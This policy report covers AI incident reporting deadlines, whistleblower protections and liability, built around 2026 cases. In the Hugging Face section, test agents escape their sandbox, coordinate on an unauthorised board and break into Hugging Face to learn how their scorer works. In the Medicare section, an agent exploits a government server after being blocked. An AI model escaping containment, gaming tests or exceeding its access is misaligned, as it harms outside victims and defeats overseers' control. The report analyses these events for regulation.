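The bank then has to classify the event as an ordinary error, a near miss (a failure that could have caused harm but didn't) or an incident it must report by law. The bank makes this choice by itself, often before it has all the facts, and it has an interest in choosing a milder label.

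The next step is to notify the bureau, the regulator and the public. The bureau needs technical details quickly so that it can fix the weakness, while a regulator mainly needs to know what happened, when, and whether it is still going on. The public can usually wait until the weakness is fixed, since earlier publicity could attract attackers. To investigate, the bank preserves the agent's logs and the exact version of the model, works out why the agent guessed the password, and checks whether it has done so before. Finally, somebody publishes the lessons so that other companies can look for the same fault.

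Investigators often get the cause of an incident wrong at first, so it is sensible to require a short notice at once and a fuller account later. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, developers who signed the safety chapter send the AI Office an initial report, update it at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

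Aviation also collects reports of near misses. Since 1976 the US space agency, NASA, has run a confidential system in which pilots and air traffic controllers report their own mistakes. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. NASA removes the names from the reports and can warn everyone about a hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, before it causes a crash. The three state AI laws have no equivalent for near misses.

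### What developers must report, and how fast

California's SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

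The first three require actual harm. Only the fourth covers a warning sign, and it excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out.

A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists what the report must contain, including the incident's date and nature. The state may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

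The public can also report incidents, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). A company that discovers someone else's agent in its systems could therefore report it directly to the state, although the event would still have to meet the same definition of an incident.

Illinois's list is similar, but the deadline is much shorter. Developers must tell the emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, according to the National Law Review. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger also applies there. New York also allows 72 hours. When Governor Hochul announced the law, she said the period starts once the developer has determined that an incident occurred.

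| | What triggers a report | Deadline | The clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The four kinds of incident above | 15 days | Discovers the incident |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours | Determines that an incident occurred |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours | Has facts supporting a reasonable belief |
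| EU code of practice | Serious harm to infrastructure, security, health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days | Becomes aware that its model was involved |

The wording in the last column could matter more than the number of hours. A developer that investigates slowly can put off "determining" that an incident occurred for weeks. Illinois's rule makes this kind of delay harder, because a developer reaches a reasonable belief well before it is certain.

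The EU code's reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. It makes sense to allow more time for a death than for a cyberattack, because an attack can spread to other victims within hours, while it may take longer to find out that a model was involved in a death. The AI Act itself requires these reports "without undue delay", so developers that didn't sign the code must report but have no fixed deadline.

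Seventy-two hours is a reasonable limit for a notice that needs only a few sentences. A short deadline does produce less detailed first reports, which a state office with few technical staff may not know how to use. Any developer that has to report in all three states will in practice follow the shortest deadline.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and from press coverage.

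| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents leave their test environment and break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |
| August 18 | OpenAI reports tighter containment, wider monitoring and slower training |
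| August 21 | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish detailed reports |

Hugging Face, the victim, detected and stopped the attack on its own systems. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* summarises OpenAI's preliminary account of how the attack began. OpenAI was running an internal test of hacking ability on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype it never meant to release. The test environment was supposed to have no internet connection, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in an intermediary server that supplied software packages and used it to get online. They then combined further flaws with login credentials to get into Hugging Face, where they obtained information that could help them cheat on the test.

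METR, the evaluation organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour separately. It found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers, which would be the simplest explanation.

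This difference matters because a developer that thinks its agents wanted the answers might hide the answers better and consider the problem solved, while agents that want to know how a scorer works would still have a reason to break out. METR publicly gave its own interpretation even though it relied on free computing credits from OpenAI.

California said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the billion dollars that SB 53 uses to define a catastrophe. The fourth category in the law's definition of a reportable incident comes closest, since the agents did get around OpenAI's controls, but they would also have had to do so by deceiving OpenAI and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI agent can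 therefore break into another company and take its data without creating any duty to report under SB 53.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon afterwards. Citing Politico's coverage, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of these incidents triggered the law either.

OpenAI then proposed two amendments. The first, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". OpenAI limits these to conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The second would strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls.

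The first amendment would close an important gap because it applies before release. But the wording OpenAI published is about monitoring and includes no duty to report the findings, no deadline and no duty to tell the victim. It also leaves out harmful conduct that doesn't bypass security controls, such as the visa applications that Anthropic's models sent to the State Department. A stronger amendment would require developers to report any unauthorised action against an outside party, whether or not they have released the model.

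State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. These incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of its controls. The Hugging Face attack fits that description much better, although OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack made a critical harm, such as mass casualties, more likely.

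OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Its position on SB 53 was less clear. In August 2025 it sent Newsom a letter asking for state rules that matched federal and international ones, but Diario TI notes that the letter never named the bill. The publication therefore considers the request a change of emphasis rather than a reversal.

### The Medicare breach

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records of billions of training and evaluation runs for other cases of models misbehaving. It found a previously unnoticed break-in at an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Dates in this account are in Australian time.

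| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19, 4–5 am (June 18 in the US) | An OpenAI agent breaks into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| September 10, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| September 11, 2:12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email |
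| September 14 | They begin checking whether the weakness is real |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the incident |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |
| November 10 | The government announces its plans for a law |
| November 23 | The government tables the emails and messages |

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the statistics site for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site blocked it several times. The agent found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the site's program files and settings,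 listed other files, and created a small test file on the server.

The direct harm was minor. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Albanese said when he announced the breach that there was no evidence it had seen personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But the agent could write to a government server, and a site that held patient records might have had the same weakness.

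The email arrived 83 days after the break-in. (Counts of 84 days combine the American date of the break-in with the Australian date of the email.) OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what had happened, then at least 29 more to tell the agency. Better monitoring would have shortened the first delay, but the second depended on the company's priorities. OpenAI may have needed some of those 29 days to verify the finding, but it could have sent a three-line warning before finishing its investigation. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

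The government was slow too. OpenAI emailed its message to an address meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The news reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. By then some officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. A reporting duty needs a recipient who can recognise an urgent report and knows whom to call.

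Early accounts of the incident were also incomplete. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the agent's contact with the Institute of Health and Welfare and two other websites as apparently normal use of public information. The later documents show that the agent had tried to get non-public data from the institute.

### How the legal clocks would have run

None of the four sets of deadlines starts from the event itself. If each had covered both break-ins, a first report would have been due by the dates below.

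| Rule | Hugging Face, counting from July 20 | Medicare, counting from August 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois and New York, 72 hours | July 23 | August 15 |
| EU code, 5 days for a cyberattack | July 25 | August 17 |
| California, 15 days | August 4 | August 27 |
| What OpenAI did | Public disclosure on July 21 | Email on September 10 |

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack sooner than any of these rules would have required, but it missed every deadline in the Medicare case. The most likely reason is that Hugging Face had already gone public and was looking for the culprit, while nobody in Australia knew that anything had happened. Reporting duties are therefore most valuable when the victim hasn't noticed the incident, which is also when a regulator will find it hardest to detect violations.

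The table is hypothetical. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and neither event fits the state definitions well. The EU code comes closest to covering them because its list includes cyberattacks, but it is uncertain whether the code applies to an unreleased prototype or to a victim in Australia.

Setting reporting deadlines from the date of discovery also gives developers some reason not to look for incidents. A company with poor monitoring finds fewer incidents to report, while OpenAI's search of its own records led to a diplomatic dispute for the company. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring developers to monitor, as OpenAI proposes, or by counting the deadline from when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident. The second rule would lead to arguments about what counts as reasonable care, but regulators could settle many of them by checking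 how long the relevant logs went unread.

### Australia's planned law

Australia was already preparing AI legislation before it learned of the breach. In July 2026 the government promised national standards for AI in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, a media release that builds on the government's expectations for data centres. A new office in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet is drafting the standards. The department's *Office of AI* describes an early focus on copyright and on data centres' energy and water use. In August parliament appointed a joint committee to examine whether existing laws were adequate, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

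The breach added safety to this agenda. A rapid multi-agency review led by Albanese's department made 18 recommendations. The government published them on November 10 and accepted them all, but it has not released the full review. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

On the same day, Albanese and three other ministers announced mandatory rules for frontier AI companies that operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the six proposed duties. Companies would have to secure their models both during development and after release, manage serious risks, accept independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks, keep up with new standards and notify the government "rapidly" of incidents. A new regulator would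 enforce the rules, with technical help from the AI Safety Institute.

The duty to secure models during development responds most directly to the Medicare case, because the agent was internal. The review also recommended considering deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyberattacks by agents. If that recommendation becomes law, developers will have to report some events that SB 53 does not cover.

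The Australian government has not defined a frontier AI company or an incident, or said how many hours "rapidly" means. It expects to introduce a bill in early 2027, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, also wants to know who will carry out the evaluations and investigations, and whether they will have the skills.

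Ministers also have to decide how a company's report may be used against it. In October the joint committee recommended wider "limited use" protections, which would restrict how the government uses information that a company volunteers about unauthorised activity. The ministers' announcement did not mention these protections, though the review recommended exploring something similar. Such protection encourages early reports, as it does in aviation, but it could let a careless company avoid punishment by confessing first. One solution is to protect the contents of a prompt report but let investigators use evidence they find elsewhere, and to give late reports no protection.

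### Why incident counts do not measure the rate

The AI Incident Database, a public archive that anyone can contribute to, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. These figures are not enough to conclude that danger also rose by 55%.

Editors rely largely on news reports, so an incident usually has to become public and interest a journalist before it enters the database. A deepfake of a celebrity easily qualifies, but the shopkeeper's refusal almost certainly doesn't, even if the same fault affected thousands of people. No outsider could have recorded the June Medicare breach before September, and OpenAI might never have searched for it without the Hugging Face attack. More press attention to AI can also increase the number of recorded incidents, even if the systems behave as before.

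The total also depends on what editors treat as a single incident. An editor could enter the 20 visa applications from Anthropic's models as one incident or 20. And an invented example of a fake video counts as much as a failure that closes a hospital.

Even a complete count of incidents would have to be divided by the amount of use to show whether the rate had changed. If people used AI systems twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, a 55% rise in incidents would mean incidents per use had fallen by about 22%. If use had grown by only 20%, they would have risen by about 29%. Nobody outside the companies has reliable figures for use across the industry.

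The database is still useful because an engineer building a customer agent can look up how similar agents have failed, and a journalist can check whether a company has had the same problem before. To estimate a rate, outsiders would need developers to search a known number of runs in a consistent way and publish what they found. OpenAI has already searched billions of runs, so it could make a good start by publishing the number of unauthorised actions it found, by type and severity.

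California's first annual summary of incident reports is due in January 2027. Because the definition is narrow, the summary may contain few incidents or none. Readers could infer from a low count that few events met the legal definition, but not how often models had escaped their developers' control.

### Why employees need protection

OpenAI's security team knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before Australia did. Employees are often the only people who can tell outsiders about an event like this, a skipped safety test or a misleading report, but they risk their jobs, and sometimes a large part of their savings, by doing so.

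Contracts can keep employees quiet. A non-disclosure agreement prohibits sharing confidential information, which at an AI company may include almost everything about an unreleased model. A non-disparagement agreement prohibits criticism, even criticism that reveals nothing confidential. Either agreement is more threatening when the company also controls the employee's shares.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement was confidential, so people who signed it could not explain their silence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the requirement and said that it had never taken anyone's earned shares.

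A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly protected reports of illegal conduct, while many AI risks were not yet covered by any law.

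The letter asked companies to stop using agreements that prohibit criticism about risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. It also asked them to support open criticism and not to punish employees who go public after other channels fail. The signatories accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets. Companies were most likely to resist the request about going public, because no official would have checked the employee's claims first.

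### Who is protected, and for saying what

| | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
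| Illinois, from 2027 | Covered employees | A substantial public safety risk from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Channels include an anonymous one inside large companies |
| EU | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, a public authority and, under some conditions, the public |
| Proposed US federal law | Current and former employees and contractors | AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |

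SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing covered employees for these reports and from enforcing contracts that would prevent the reports. A confidentiality agreement therefore can't stop a safety researcher from telling the attorney general that the company skipped a test it had promised in its framework. If the researcher is fired and shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and inform directors about reports every quarter.

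These protections cover only a minority of the workforce. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who works on data centres or a contractor who labels training data could see something alarming but wouldn't be covered, because safety isn't part of their job description. "Illusion" is too strong a word for the safety staff, who gain some protection, but it fits anyone who wrongly assumes that the law covers them.

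If an OpenAI safety researcher in San Francisco had wanted to warn Australia about the Medicare breach on August 13, SB 53 would not have protected the warning, because it covers reports to California and federal officials but not to foreign governments. A report to the California attorney general would have been protected only if the researcher had reasonable cause to believe that the breach revealed a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. The breach probably revealed neither, since it exposed no patient records.

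California's general whistleblower law might have helped the researcher. It protects employees who report a suspected violation of any state or federal statute to a government agency, and breaking into a computer system can be a crime. But it is unsettled whether a company commits that crime when its agent breaks in without anyone intending it. The researcher would have had to work through this question, probably without showing colleagues the confidential details, and risk their career on the answer. Many people in that position would say nothing. The law would be easier to use if it protected any good-faith report of an unauthorised action by a model to the authority responsible for the victim.

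New York's frontier law has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects workers from retaliation for reporting conduct that they reasonably believe is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The labour law is broader than SB 53 in one respect, since it covers former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff.

Companies are reasonably concerned about confidential material, because an employee who publishes a model's weights, or a working method for getting dangerous answers out of it, could cause the harm they meant to prevent. SB 53 addresses this by protecting only reports made to officials or people inside the company. If the attorney general's office does nothing, the employee has no protected next step. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual anonymised report on the disclosures the office has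 reviewed, so outsiders should at least learn whether anyone is making reports.

### The EU's channel and the federal bill

In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an online tool through which people who work with an AI developer can report suspected breaches of the AI Act. They can write in any official EU language, remain anonymous, and exchange messages with the office through a secure inbox. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. Before then, some people who used the tool had no specific legal protection against retaliation.

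Under the directive, an authority normally has three months to tell a whistleblower what it has done about a report, or six in justified cases. If it takes no appropriate action in that time, the person can go public and keep their protection. They can also go public straight away if they have reasonable grounds to believe the public interest is in imminent or obvious danger. A non-disclosure agreement can't make them liable for a report that meets the directive's conditions, as long as they reasonably believed they had to reveal the information to expose the breach.

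The directive would probably do little to protect the researcher in San Francisco. They could send a report to the AI Office, but their employer could argue that European employment protections don't apply to staff in California. Most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States, so many of the best-informed employees may be able to use the European channel without being protected.

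The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would fill much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a version in the House. Employees and contractors throughout the country could file a retaliation complaint with the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. They could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay. An employment contract could not waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

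The bill would also protect someone who reports a substantial danger that breaks no existing law, addressing the main gap that the "Right to Warn" letter identified. It would still not protect a report made directly to a foreign government. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

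## Imposing penalties and compensating harm

The authorities learn from incident reports and employees' disclosures that something has gone wrong. A regulator can then enforce a law, an injured person can sue, or a public body such as a congressional committee can investigate.

### How a regulator brings a case

Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue a developer for skipping a safety test that it promised in its framework. The office might learn about the missing test from an employee or from a gap in the transparency report, and it can subpoena documents. To win, it has to show that the developer made the promise and broke it, but not that the model hurt anyone.

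SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Developer C in the earlier example also has to publish a transparency report, but SB 53 sets no fine if it doesn't.

The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model, or require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, without going to court first. Before it imposes a fine, it must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The provider can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

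| Law | Maximum penalty | Who seeks or imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general, through a court |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general, through a court |
| Illinois, SB 315, from 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general, through a court |
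| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, prohibited uses of AI | 7% of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | National authorities |

The New York legislature first passed limits of $10 million and $30 million, and the final version cut both by 90%.

### What a fine costs a large developer

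For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of turnover, or about 26 minutes' worth. A fine of 3% of turnover is $600 million, or about 11 days' worth.

Suppose that skipping a safety test lets this company release a model early and earn an extra $50 million. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to be caught. A $600 million fine would make skipping the test unprofitable if the chance of paying it exceeded 50/600, or about 8%. Fines under the American laws could come closer to that size if a court counted many violations, but a developer that skips one test before one release may well have committed only one.

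Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the European figure overstates the likely cost. The largest fine under the GDPR, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was about 1.1% of the company's turnover the year before. The law allowed up to 4%.

Losing access to a market can matter more than a fine. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned about four weeks later with an age check and clearer information for users. Illinois also makes market access conditional on filing a statement of contacts and owners, but the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to National Law Review. That adds up to $365,000 a year, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in every ten minutes or so.

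Officials can also gain influence when a company needs their approval. In 2025 OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware to convert its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which has to consider its mission as well as its shareholders. WTOP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) reports that the two officials used the review to demand better protection for young users after several deaths. They consented that October, on conditions that included safety oversight by the nonprofit. Officials have this influence only while the company needs their approval, though the conditions can last longer.

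Damage to a company's reputation is harder to put a monetary value on. Business customers may avoid a supplier that a court has found to be dishonest, and the companies named in the face-analysis audits described earlier improved their products without being fined. Bad publicity is less of a threat to a company whose customers have few alternatives.

### The enforcement record

By early December 2026, authorities did not appear to have issued a fine or an order, or filed a lawsuit, under any frontier AI law. The powers to enforce these laws are less than a year old or have yet to take effect.

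In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first well-known accusation under SB 53. It said that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that it had to apply those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous, and a prosecutor would first have to prove what that wording meant.

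xAI's challenge to California's separate law on training data has been more active in the courts. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, noted in January that the state had not yet enforced it. A federal judge has since refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to The American Bazaar.

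California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been preparing to bring more AI cases. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes his plan to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". On November 16, 2026, he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under older, broader laws. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law but doesn't mention SB 53.

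The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state also claims that unsafe testing is a nuisance because it endangers a considerable number of people and this harm outweighs the testing's social value. In *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

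Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total depends on how the court counts violations. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 episodes as one violation each by both named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. Counting misleading statements as violations could add far more. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 242,000 violations.

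The orders Bonta requested may matter more than the penalties. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would also force the company to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments. SB 53, California's law for frontier models, does not prescribe either measure in such detail. If Bonta wins, the state will have done more about the break-in through a general consumer law than through SB 53.

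### What an injured person has to prove

The main purpose of a private claim is compensation, so the claimant has to prove harm as well as misconduct. In a negligence case, they must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and that the defendant's carelessness caused their loss. In a product liability case, they usually have to show that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

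Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that American courts consider industry custom when deciding what counts as careless, but don't treat it as decisive. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly sailed without one, because a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary standards, such as NIST's risk management framework, can already influence negligence cases by helping to define reasonable practice.

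The comparison in the tugboat case amounts to a rule that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose that a properly isolated test environment costs a developer $2 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million break-in from 5% to 1%. The expected harm falls from $5 million to $1 million, a reduction of $4 million, so the developer should have paid for the environment. Showing that its rivals had not done so either would be a poor defence. A court would have to estimate these figures, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's files.

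Getting evidence is often the hardest part of a claim. An American claimant can use discovery, a procedure in which each side must hand over relevant documents before trial. But discovery is expensive, and it can't go far until the case has survived early motions to dismiss it. In much of Europe, courts have traditionally given claimants far less access to a defendant's documents.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

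Suing the company that deployed a system can be simple. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

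In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after its website chatbot gave a customer, Moffatt, inaccurate information. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, since it was part of Air Canada's website. It found that the airline owed Moffatt reasonable care to make sure its information was accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was less reliable than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

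Moffatt didn't have to explain why the chatbot made the mistake, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. He had a screenshot of the answer and a clear financial loss, and the company was easy to identify. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply well to a bank whose agent gives a customer the wrong repayment date. It would help less with the shopkeeper's refusal, which involved no false statement.

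### Raine v. OpenAI

Claims against developers over injuries are much harder. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They claimed that ChatGPT was a defective product that had encouraged their son and given him harmful information, and that OpenAI had failed to warn families of known dangers.

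OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Thubron in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company's main arguments were that Adam had broken its terms of use, which prohibit seeking advice about self-harm, that he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that people around him had ignored his appeals for help. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used the chatbot in "the very way it was programmed to act".

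The misuse argument looks weaker than the one about causation. A developer can foresee that distressed teenagers will talk to a chatbot about their distress, whatever its terms prohibit, and product makers usually have to consider foreseeable misuse. Proving that ChatGPT's replies caused the harm is harder, because several causes may have contributed. California law generally requires a claimant to show that a defect was a substantial factor in the harm, but not that it was the only cause.

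The evidence in this case is unusually detailed because ChatGPT saved the conversations. According to the parents' complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. OpenAI says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The company has filed the full conversations with the court under seal, so the public can't read them.

Press coverage of newer cases against OpenAI in October and November 2026 mentions no judgment in the Raine case, so the questions of defect and causation still appear to be open. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) covers three more suits filed in San Francisco in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two by adults who say ChatGPT caused their psychosis. The Associated Press reports that at least eight American states are also suing over harm to ChatGPT users. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over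 Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT.

In an early ruling that favoured claimants, a federal judge in Florida in May 2025 let a mother's case over her 14-year-old son's death proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others on undisclosed terms. The families may have received compensation, but no jury examined the companies' conduct, and other parents learned little about it. A 2025 Senate bill would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let individuals and federal and state attorneys general sue developers and deployers, according to Faegre Drinker (2025).

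Some claimants want to prevent future harm instead of being paid for past harm. On November 12, 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Unlike the attorney general, private claimants under this law must have lost money or property. The state's highest court has accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to a threat, but persuading a judge to stop an industry's research will be far harder.

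### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes product liability claims easier and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Models already on sale by then stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantially updated model counts as a new product.

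The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A case like the Raines' can illustrate how the directive helps the claimant with the evidence.

A family in Germany might sue over a chatbot released in 2027. If their chat logs and medical report make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of how the chatbot responds to distressed teenagers. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the chatbot was defective if the developer refuses to comply, or if the chatbot breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.

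Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the harm is of a kind that the defect typically causes. If the technology is so complex that the family would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or causation even after disclosure, showing that the defect or causal link is likely may be enough. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the teenager never saw the replies at issue.

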